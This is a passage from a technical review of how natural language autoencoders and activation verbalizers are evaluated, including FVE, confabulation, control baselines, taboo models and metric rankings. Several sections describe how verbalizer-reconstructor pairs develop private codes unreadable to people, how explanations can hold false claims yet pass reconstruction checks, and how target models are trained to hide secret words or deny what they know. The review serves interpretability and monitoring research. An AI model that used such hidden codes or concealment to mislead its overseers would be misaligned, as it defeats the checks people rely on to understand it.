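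However, explanations do not need false details to score well. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* continued the training with an extra reward for the share of an explanation's names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 steps this share rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Although an exact-match reward could encourage the verbalizer to copy, the result shows that explanations with very different accuracy can have almost the same FVE.

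Sood used explanations from 200 conversations in which a user stated an opinion before asking a question. Sood added a sentence to each explanation correctly stating whether the opinion had changed the target model's answer, then tried the opposite sentence and an unrelated one of similar length. Reconstructions were no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and both led to worse reconstructions than the unrelated sentence.

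Sood concludes that reconstruction training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting influence. That is plausible, but there is another possible cause. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's explanations, so if these rarely mention influence, it can't learn what such mentions imply about the activation. Mentioning influence then doesn't improve reconstruction, so the verbalizer isn't rewarded for it, even if the information could in principle be useful.

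These results suggest that the reconstructor is not a reliable fact-checker. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this by using the reconstructor to convert several rival accounts of a conversation into vectors, then choosing the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. With the original wording of the accounts, this method achieved about 18 per cent of the possible improvement over the floor for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 28 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. With paraphrased accounts, it gave no significant improvement for either model.

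Optimizing against the score makes it even less trustworthy. Dingeto edited explanations to contain a false claim but still reconstruct the activation as well as possible, and this removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that the false claim would otherwise have caused. Rewarding a verbalizer for grounded claims raised the measured reward because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before.

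### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people cannot read. For example, paragraph order might come to indicate the language of the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments without a warm start, where some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while FVE kept rising.

The finished NLAs were tested for codes by rewriting their explanations and measuring FVE again. Rewriting should break a code that depends on exact words or their order. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French all lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. Removing contradictory claims and condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but both remove information as well as wording, so they would lower FVE even without a code.

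This is good evidence against codes in the wording, but a code can also lie in the meaning. For example, a verbalizer could always write "ship" when the activation represents a moon and "moon" when it represents a ship, and the reconstructor could learn to switch them back. A French translation would preserve the switch, so FVE would stay high while the explanations misled every reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score changes if someone relabels every explanation consistently and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling. A high score therefore can't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings. The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, and the warm start makes them less likely because both models begin with ordinary English.

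In a small artificial setting, Dingeto found false words that the reconstruction depended on, and called them private codes. The source texts were stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the correct value of every detail was known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet reached in the text, so the activation could not have contained it.

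Using a reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer can reveal a private code between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor. When Dingeto did this, the share of coded details that were grounded fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True details remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* applied a similar check to two released NLAs, again using the task of choosing between rival accounts. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor did no worse than the original one. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on accounts in their original wording, which suggests that this NLA has some private conventions. These conventions do not explain why the explanations failed to separate true accounts from false ones, since the Qwen explanations failed as well. Dingeto's small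 models show that the training can produce codes, but there is little sign so far that such codes dominate the released NLAs.

### Copying the source text

A verbalizer could also get a high score by repeating the source text. The target model computed the activation from that text, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the same layers, so given the full text it could in principle repeat the computation. Bazzani and Mossing call this a degenerate solution because the explanation would satisfy the training objective without telling an auditor anything new.

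Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes see whole sentences from the source text in NLA explanations, but copying does not dominate. Explanations have fewer than 500 tokens, and many of the source texts used in training are longer, so the verbalizer cannot copy those in full.

An explanation may not need to describe the whole source text, because the end of the text matters most for reconstruction. The Gemma explanations in *Some observations about NLA explanations* nearly always had three parts. The first described the type of document, the second quoted and explained some of the surrounding text, and the third discussed the last token. Reconstruction got much worse without the third part but only slightly worse without the first two. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on warm-start summaries that contained only the part about the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67, compared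 with 0.70 for their standard NLA.

Much of the remaining text seems to add little to the score. In *NLA explanations can be shortened*, a small length penalty during training shortened a Qwen3-8B NLA's explanations by about 40 per cent, with only a small loss of FVE. Shorter text is easier to read, but a length penalty presumably removes whatever contributes least to reconstruction, which could include a claim about the model's aims.

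A reconstructor can do well even with a description whose writer had no access to the activation. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* cites an experiment in which a language model invented descriptions from the source text alone, and the reconstructor did about as well with them as with the verbalizer's explanations. FVE therefore can't show whether an explanation contains anything beyond what a reader could infer from the text.

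### Different warm starts, similar scores

The clearest sign that FVE and truth can come apart is Zhang and Turner's comparison of NLAs with normal and deliberately false warm-start summaries.

| Warm-start summaries | FVE after warm start | FVE at end | Plausible claims at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Reconstruction training closed nearly all of the gap in FVE but left a tenfold gap in plausibility. The false summaries still had some connection to the source text. They usually quoted its last words correctly, and a false statement about a textile workshop differs from one about Beethoven. The verbalizer and reconstructor could use these patterns even though the statements were false.

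Training did remove text that carried no information. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence. Reconstruction training eliminated it in fewer than 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation cannot help the reconstructor, and it uses up some of the explanation's 150-token limit. When they had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, mentions of Carthage fell to 9 per cent of explanations within 100 steps and 0.6 per cent within 200.

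Reconstruction can therefore correct biases from the warm start that appear whatever the activation is. It does not reliably correct false statements that vary with the activation, because these can help the reconstructor as much as true ones. These experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, and the Claude NLAs make plausible claims far more often. But the reconstruction objective itself would not prevent the same problem in a larger model.

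### True information that earns nothing

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Lek and colleagues explain this with an activation that can point in one of four directions, right, left, up or down, with equal probability. Each direction is a vector of length 1, and the reconstructor must output a vector of length 1. If μ is the average of the directions that the explanation leaves open, weighted by their probabilities, the lowest possible average loss is

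L_min = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The loss therefore depends only on the average of the remaining candidates. Suppose that the activation actually points right.

| Explanation | Directions left | Length of μ | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are both true, and each rules out half of the candidates. But right and left cancel out, so "horizontal" scores no better than an empty explanation. Similarly, an explanation might be that the model has a strong opinion about a proposal, without specifying which side it takes. If the activations for the two opinions were exact opposites, this true claim would get no reward. Under this objective, a verbalizer may do better by guessing one side.

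Exact opposites are probably rare among real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. A weaker form of the problem should be more common, because a claim that rules out many candidates but hardly changes their average will add little to the score.

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA, which also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, to reward such claims. The noisy copy is

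x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise and b sets how strong it is. The verbalizer earns more when its explanation helps to remove the noise, and training repeats this at many noise levels.

Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.6, the activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5). Right and up are then equally likely, and the other two directions are unlikely. Without an explanation, the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, so the best estimate moves to about (0.80, 0) and the error falls to 0.04. The same explanation did not reduce the error under ordinary reconstruction, but it removes most of the error here because the noisy copy makes left unlikely.

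The sum of these errors over the noise levels is related to a bound on log p(h | z), the log-probability of the activation given the explanation. Flow-NLA therefore rewards an explanation for making the real activation more probable, even when the explanation doesn't change the average. In the four-direction case, "horizontal" raises the probability of the correct direction from 1/4 to 1/2.

Besides their lower assertion risk, Flow-NLAs had fewer writing defects than NLAs trained with the ordinary reward. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the blind spot caused the errors, because the new reward also changes training in other ways. Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that Flow-NLA still rewards explanations for predicting the activation, not for being right about the source text. A false name that helps the reconstructor can earn a reward under either objective.

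### Identifying an activation and describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that these problems all arise because reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the text describes what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book even if the book is filed under the wrong subject.

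The paper contrasts reconstruction with tests that intervene in the target model. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a feature for Texas that became active before the answer. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their account of the feature had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way. The target model's output was a check independent of the explanation, whereas an NLA's reconstructor learns to interpret the explanations it is supposed to test.

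Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence from interventions as well, including the steering experiment with the carrot couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation at the end of the first line:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α is the strength of the change. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme. It switched to "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of the attempts, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the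 planning. The partial success on Opus may therefore come from the choice of layer, although an imperfect reconstruction or a plan spread over several tokens could also explain it.

Because the edited explanation contains "mouse", the change may just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number, although it always gave an odd one without the formula. The researchers then edited the explanations so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward, and steered the model with the average difference from five explanations. The model still always answered with a number, and it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit didn't mention any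 particular number, so it can't have worked by promoting a word in the answer. However, the model's behaviour in this test depended on the size of the reward and on technical settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the activation is causally connected to the choice, but suggests that adding the vector may only work like adding a line to the prompt about a penalty for even numbers. If so, the effect would not show that the original activation represented a belief about rewards. The activation could also have represented the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer.

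The vector Δ depends only on the two texts and the reconstructor, so a researcher could write both texts by hand and steer the model in the same way without using the verbalizer. Successful steering therefore shows mainly that the reconstructor can translate words into activations that have the expected effect. This is useful evidence against hidden codes, because a reconstructor that assigned private meanings to "reward" and "penalty" would be unlikely to steer the model correctly. But it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer was right to mention a reward or a rabbit. Researchers could test that by editing claims known to be true or false and checking whether steering works better for the true ones.

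### Grading the four explanations

We can compute reconstruction scores for the four constructed explanations of the taboo model if we simplify the activation. Suppose it represents only the secret word, and each of the 1,000 possible nouns has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Explanation (A) names the moon, (B) describes it as Earth's natural satellite, (C) lists sun, star, moon, ship and snow, and (D) mentions only a word game with a hidden common noun. The reconstructor interprets each explanation as ordinary English and outputs the average of the vectors for the nouns that remain possible, which may be shorter than 1. The second row shows how much each explanation raises the log-probability of the right vector, which is the quantity that Flow-NLA's reward approximates.

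| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gain in log-probability (nats) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 0 |

(C) provides about three-quarters of the information in (A) but only a fifth of the FVE, because the average of five different vectors is far from each of them.

A real activation also represents the user's demand, the format of the conversation and the likely start of the reply. If these account for most of the variance, (D) could get a higher FVE than (A), although it doesn't help an auditor find the word. If a verbalizer and its reconstructor had learned to swap "moon" and "ship", the false explanation "The secret word is ship" would also have the same FVE as (A).

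## Control experiments that show whether the activation was needed

A verbalizer can score well on any of these metrics without revealing anything specific to the target model. Suppose the target model reads a sentence about the United States, and a researcher asks the verbalizer for the country's currency. The verbalizer may recover the words "United States" from the activation and add "dollar" from its own knowledge. The answer is right, but the researcher has learned only what the sentence was about. If the question contains enough clues, the verbalizer may not need the activation. Researchers can detect both problems by withholding or replacing the activation and checking whether the score falls.

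### Answering from the text alone

In the simplest control, an ordinary language model receives the source text and the question but no activation. If it does as well as the verbalizer, the test doesn't require privileged information, which is information available only from the target model's internals.

Li and colleagues ran this control on six fact-extraction tasks from earlier verbalizer papers. Llama 3.1 8B was the target model, the verbalizer and the text-only model, so all three started with the same background knowledge. The scores use the 20-token matching rule, and Patchscopes was counted as correct if any of its 32 outputs matched.

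| Task | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

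The LatentQA verbalizer significantly outperformed the text-only model on the two athlete tasks. This might indicate privileged information, but the verbalizer also gives shorter answers, which helps under a 20-token limit. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model had the highest average, at 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence of anything beyond the text, though these results don't mean that the LatentQA verbalizer ignored the activations, which were its only source of information about the text.

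The strength of this control depends on the text-only model. When Bauer and colleagues tested explanations of why a target model was about to change its line of reasoning, they used Qwen3-8B with the full text as the text-only baseline. The original oracle performed as well as this baseline with about 20 activations and better with 50, but only the oracle had special training. A fairer baseline would be a copy of the target model, trained on the same questions with text in place of activations. Since it has the same weights as the target model, it could in principle compute the activations itself. Bauer and colleagues once trained such a model and found similar performance, but they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

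### Turning the activation back into text

A verbalizer can answer from the source text only if the activations contain enough of it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues used 8.8 million web passages to train separate models, called inverters, to reconstruct texts from layer-15 activations. An ordinary chat model then answered the questions from the reconstruction.

Reconstructions from the activations of every token were nearly word for word. The chat model averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer. Reconstructions from a single activation kept the structure of a sentence but often changed the names. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on the better of two single-activation inverters averaged 0.31. Patchscopes, which also reads a single activation, averaged 0.38 with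 its 32 outputs, but only about 0.10 with one output from layer 15.

Text inversion could therefore account for most of the verbalizers' scores, although this doesn't prove that they work that way.

A well-trained inverter can beat verbalizers that answer questions directly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), an inverter reconstructs texts of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation, without being given a question. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then reads only the reconstruction and answers one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail.

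Their inverter, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, scored 0.389 after ordinary training on Llama 3.1 8B activations. The researchers then sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the inverter to prefer those that preserved names and numbers and from which Qwen3-32B could answer the questions. After four rounds, it scored 0.624. On the same activations, an activation oracle scored 0.423, a LatentQA verbalizer 0.475 and the Universal Activation Verbalizer 0.492.

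The comparison favours the inverter in two ways. Qwen3-32B provided both the training reward and the final grades, so the inverter may have learned that grader's preferences. Qwen3-32B also answered the inverter's questions, while the verbalizers, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, had to answer their own. Training and grading with the same model probably doesn't explain the whole lead. A second inverter, given the same kind of training but based on Llama 3.1 8B itself, did best at conveying the intent of harmful requests when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge (0.77, against at most 0.66 for the verbalizers).

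Zhao and colleagues also tested this Llama-based inverter on one-sentence summaries of patient notes. It invented a patient's name in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 per cent for the verbalizers. It rarely recovered the right name either (3 per cent), but a missing name is less likely to mislead a reader than a false one.

### Swapping the activation

A swap test keeps the question the same but inserts an activation from another text or another model. If the answer stays the same, the activation did not determine it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* similarly sets a baseline for its scores by shuffling the explanations so that the judge receives one from a different conversation. Any answers the judge still gets right must come from guessing or from the answer options.

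Blasi Núñez and colleagues used swaps to look for false hits on taboo models, counting how often the explanations for each model mentioned its own secret word and how often they mentioned the other models' words. Wrong words were rare, except for "book" and "song". With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared for 40 per cent of the activations that came from models hiding some other word. If the model that hides "book" had a hit rate of 60 per cent, only 20 points would be specific to that model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that these false hits explain why the two words seemed so much easier to find than most others.

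Swapping activations can rule out text inversion only if the activations come from matching texts. If the texts differ, a verbalizer that recovers each text will also give two different answers.

### The same words in different contexts

AObench's Activation Sensitivity test takes activations from identical tokens that follow different text and gives them to the oracle. For instance, the words "so the answer must be" could come after a problem about trains or one about a loan. The oracle passes if its answers differ meaningfully.

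Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test with their new training methods, and call the test a relatively clean check that an oracle doesn't just read the tokens in front of it. But the oracle may still pass by recovering the earlier text, since the activation also contains traces of it. The test also doesn't require the answers to be right.

Running the same text through different models is a stricter control. Torrielli and colleagues applied one NLA to three taboo models built from the same base model. The chat template and the user's message were identical, but the explanations named a different secret word for each model. Text inversion would have produced the same text each time, and the NLA's own knowledge did not change, so the difference must have come from the activations.

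Karvonen and colleagues removed most of the text's influence by giving the oracle the differences between two models' activations on the same text. The models were an original and a fine-tuned copy, and the text was a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the copy had learned, such as giving risky financial advice. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the topic. However, it could also talk to both models, and agents that relied on conversation alone did only slightly worse.

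### Facts that only the target model knows

The PersonaQA datasets combine these ideas by planting facts in the target model that neither the text nor the verbalizer contains. The target model reads only "My name is" followed by a name. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six attributes.

| Dataset | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
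| PersonaQA (attributes fit the name) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both verbalizers scored much lower when they could no longer infer the answers from the names. Guessing can account for most of Patchscopes' remaining score on the shuffled data.

Li and colleagues then graded the answers for the shuffled model against the original attributes. The LatentQA verbalizer's answers matched the shuffled country 3 per cent of the time and the original country 94 per cent, although the target model had learned only the shuffled facts. This is the clearest evidence that the verbalizer answered from its own associations with the names.

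The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the invented facts fairly well, with 50 to 92 per cent accuracy depending on the attribute. But the verbalizer had to produce words such as "Zephyrball", which it had never seen. It might have detected something about the person's favourite sport without being able to name the sport.

So Li and colleagues trained the verbalizers on the fantasy world too, with a larger set of 200 people but at most ten possible values for each attribute. In one experiment, they trained the target model on all the people and tested the verbalizer on 40 who were not in its own training data. In another, they trained the verbalizer on the people but used an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on any of them, as the target model.

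| Who knows the tested people | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

When the target model lacked the relevant knowledge, the verbalizers still did about as well as before. They would have scored zero if they had only translated the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers report their own knowledge as if it came from the target model.

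But guessing may explain part of both rows. With ten equally common values, a verbalizer that guesses from the list will be right 10 per cent of the time, and more often if some values are more common than others or if it has 32 tries. A probe trained on the target model's activations averaged 0.25 on the 40 people, so it's also unclear how much information about them the activations contained. Testing both verbalizers with names that neither model was trained on would give the guessing rate.

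### Why activation oracles did better

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles found about 14 per cent of the attributes in their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, and 35 per cent with Claude Haiku 3.5. The target prompt was the same as in Li and colleagues' study, but much else differed:

| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer training | LatentQA data | LatentQA data, yes-or-no questions and word prediction |
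| Target models | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Prompt to the verbalizer | "The favorite food of", to complete | "What is this person's favorite food?" |
| Activations | layers 1 to 15, scores averaged | middle layer |
| Matching | first 20 tokens | whole answer, with some synonyms |

The oracle's training probably matters most for the open models. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on LatentQA data also did poorly, and the other training tasks improved results substantially. Training data can't explain the result for Claude Haiku 3.5, because every training mixture performed about equally well on it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have learned the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracles contributed.

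Luck is unlikely to explain the 14 per cent. Many attributes belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so an oracle that gave one of these attributes as its answer every time would be right 3 to 5 per cent of the time. A few attributes, such as popular sports, may be more common. Swapping two people's activations would measure the guessing rate directly.

For taboo models, we can calculate the limit on guessing. The prompts and the question are the same for all twenty models, so an oracle that ignores the activation must give each word wᵢ the same probability p(wᵢ) whichever model is under test. If every model has the same number of prompts and the oracle names one word per answer, its expected accuracy is

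(1/20) · Σᵢ p(wᵢ) ≤ 1/20 = 5%

because the probabilities of twenty different words can't add up to more than 1. Text inversion can't raise this limit, since the text is also the same. The oracle's 21 per cent is therefore good evidence that it used the activations.

A score below the limit doesn't prove the opposite. An oracle trained only on LatentQA data scored 4.4 per cent when it received the activations of the whole prompt, but 21.6 per cent when it received only the activation at the start of the reply.

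Karvonen and colleagues report two more tests with planted secrets. In one, the target model has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it. The oracle identified the gender 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In the other, the target model follows an encoded instruction, which the oracle recovered in 59 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The second test is weaker evidence of privileged information, because Karvonen and colleagues describe the code as base64, a standard encoding that a text-only reader could also decode.

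### What a verbalizer can do that a text reader cannot

Bauer and colleagues argue that activation oracles would still be useful for interpretability even if a text-only model matched them on every task, because it is interesting to know whether a specific activation contains a piece of information. A text-only model can't identify the layer at which the target model recognizes "Diana, Princess of Wales", since the text is the same at every layer. Bauer and colleagues also mention auditing different models, which may process the same text differently.

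Even if a model could pass a test by reading the text alone, the test can still compare two verbalizers. Both receive the same activations, so the one that extracts more from them usually scores better. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a judge had to match each explanation to its conversation, which is easy for anyone who can read the conversation. NLA explanations gave the judge at least 73 per cent of the possible improvement over the floor, an activation oracle's output at most 60 per cent, and the logit lens at most 21 per cent. These scores don't show whether the explanations have the same content. For Gemma, the overlap between the concepts in the NLA's and the oracle's texts was at most 25 per cent of the possible improvement over shuffled pairs.

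Bauer and colleagues concede that such oracles would be no better than a text reader for monitoring. A tool that does only as well as reading the transcript, as happened on CHIVE, adds nothing for someone who already has the transcript and wants to know whether a model is misbehaving.

### Reporting the gain over a baseline

Raw scores hide how much of the result a model could have achieved without the activation. Zhao and colleagues make this visible in their two case studies by giving a floor, where the answering model receives no text, and a ceiling, where it receives the original text. From these we can calculate the share of the possible improvement, with the measured ceiling in place of a perfect score:

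gain = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The table applies this to the Llama-based inverter after four rounds of preference training.

| What the answer must identify | Score | Floor | Ceiling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a harmful request | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 88% |
| Intent of a harmful request | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 76% |
| Patient's main complaint | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 45% |
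| Patient's age, within two years | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Patient's sex | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0% |

The answering model did equally well on the patient's sex with or without the inverter's reconstructions, but the reconstructions provided almost half of the possible improvement on the main complaint. Judging by the raw scores alone, the inverter would seem better at conveying the patient's sex than the complaint.

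The right baseline depends on the claim. A baseline that gets no text shows whether the activation contributed anything, including information about the source text. A verbalizer that is claimed to provide privileged information has to beat a model that has read the text. The LatentQA verbalizer's score of 0.64 on the six fact tasks may be far above the no-text baseline, but it only matches the model that has read the text.

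A weak baseline can also create a false gain. On the plain version of PersonaQA, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72 per cent of the time and the text-only model 36 per cent. This 36-point gain shrank to one point on the shuffled version, which suggests that it didn't come from privileged information. The 20-token limit had probably made the baseline too low by penalizing the text-only model's long answers.

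### Grading the four explanations

The four constructed explanations are for a taboo model that hides "moon". To see how well they could score by luck, we suppose each verbalizer ignores the activation and writes the same sentence for all twenty taboo models. (A) names the moon, (B) describes it as Earth's natural satellite, (C) lists sun, star, moon, ship and snow, and (D) mentions only a word game with a hidden common noun. We assume "moon", "ship" and "snow" are among the twenty secret words but "sun" and "star" are not.

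| Share of the twenty models for which ... | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the explanation contains the secret word | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| the explanation names or describes the secret word | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| the explanation is true or plausible | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |

A score of 21 per cent is more than four times what a verbalizer could get by always writing (A), but only six percentage points above what it could get with the list in (C). If a verbalizer listed any five of the twenty secret words every time, it would score 25 per cent without using the activation.

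## How the choice of metric changes the ranking of methods

The ranking of verbalizers can depend on the metric used to score them. For example, Lek and colleagues ran the same tests on three NLAs for one target model, Qwen2.5-7B: the NLA that Anthropic released, their own rerun of Anthropic's recipe, and Flow-NLA, which uses a different reward.

| Measure | Released | Rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
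| Classification accuracy | 79.4% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Continuation accuracy | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Behaviour (macro-F1) | 82.7% | 74.9% | 72.9% |
| Assertion risk (lower is better) | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Confabulated token coverage (lower is better) | 74.8% | 68.3% | 54.7% |
| Writing defects per explanation (lower is better) | 2.45 | 1.63 | 0.99 |

For the last row, a judge that sees only the explanation counts unclear wording, contradictions and filler.

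The continuation and behaviour tests put the released NLA first, the rerun second and Flow-NLA last. Assertion risk gives exactly the reverse order. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures this kind of agreement. It compares the methods two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of methods, C is the number of pairs that both metrics put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Three NLAs form three pairs, and continuation accuracy and assertion risk put all three in opposite orders, so τ = (0 − 3)/3 = −1. The value is also −1 for behaviour and assertion risk. Classification accuracy gives the same ranking as assertion risk, so its τ is 1 with assertion risk and −1 with continuation accuracy, even though the same reader model answers both the classification and the continuation questions.

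### Which gaps are larger than the noise

Three methods have only six possible orders, so two unrelated metrics would rank them in reverse order one time in six. Kendall's τ also ignores the size of the gaps between methods, so a difference of one test item counts as much as a difference of fifty.

The continuation test has 500 documents, and the three NLAs got 490, 488 and 483 right. The largest gap is seven documents, or 1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

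√[0.98 · 0.02/500 + 0.966 · 0.034/500] ≈ 0.010

or about one point, so the gap could easily be chance. This calculation treats the two results as independent, but the NLAs were tested on the same documents. A paired test might therefore find a real difference. It would reach the usual 5 per cent significance level only if Flow-NLA got at most one of the released NLA's ten failures right.

Macro-F1 has no simple formula for its standard error, but treating it as an accuracy over the behaviour test's 248 conversations gives a rough estimate. By that estimate, the released NLA's leads of 7.8 and 9.8 points are about 2.1 and 2.6 standard errors, so they are probably real. The rerun's two-point lead over Flow-NLA is only half a standard error.

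The gaps in assertion risk, 8.9 and 11.8 points, are much clearer. With 1,344 source texts, each would be about seven standard errors even if every explanation were either completely right or completely wrong, which would make the scores as noisy as possible.

The released NLA's explanations are probably better for predicting behaviour, and they contain more unsupported claims. The results don't establish how the methods rank on classification or continuation, so the evidence doesn't fully support the perfect reversal.

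For each of their own training runs, Lek and colleagues compared the last few checkpoints (saved versions of the NLA) and chose the one with the best average on classification, continuation and behaviour. This slightly favours their own NLAs on these tests, so it doesn't explain the released NLA's lead on behaviour. A different random seed might still change the result, because the standard errors reflect only the choice of test items.

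The pattern holds only partly for the other two target models. The table shows each test's τ with assertion risk. Apertus-v1.5-8B has no released NLA, so each of its τ values comes from a single pair and could only be 1 or −1.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Continuation | −1 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Behaviour | −1 | 0.33 | −1 |

On Gemma, Flow-NLA has the lowest assertion risk (60.8 per cent) and the highest behaviour score (84.8 per cent). But the three behaviour scores are within 2.4 points of each other, and the continuation scores differ by at most two documents. On Apertus, Flow-NLA is four points behind on behaviour, which is about one standard error. The sign changes in the table are therefore mostly noise, because the scores are nearly tied.

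Flow-NLA has the lowest assertion risk, the lowest token coverage and the fewest writing defects on all three models. Assertion risk and token coverage use the same claim labels, so we would expect them to agree. The count of writing defects is a more independent check because its judge isn't given the source text, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the judge for all three metrics.

### Rankings that change during training

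Metrics can also disagree about which checkpoint of a single NLA is best. Lek and colleagues compared FVE during training with a confabulation index:

I(t) = ½ · [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R(t) is the assertion risk after t updates, D(t) is the number of writing defects per explanation, and t = 0 is the end of the warm start. The confabulation index starts at 1 and rises as the explanations get worse. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. A researcher who chose the checkpoint with the highest FVE would therefore tend to get one with a high index.

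The name of the index is somewhat misleading, because writing defects account for most of its rise. Defects increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and ended at around 1.5, so they roughly doubled or tripled. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 points, or about a sixth, from a starting level of around 70 per cent. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the errors, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Flow-NLA's results suggest that reconstruction quality and errors need not rise together.

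Bazzani and Mossing found a similar split between tests of usefulness. They averaged twelve training runs (four recipes with three random seeds each). All scores improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for describing mathematical reasoning and identifying a book's period fell, while reconstruction and the taboo score kept improving. A comparison between steps 100 and 500 would therefore favour the earlier NLA on two tests and the later one on taboo. One unlucky seed can't explain this pattern, because it appears in the average over all the runs.

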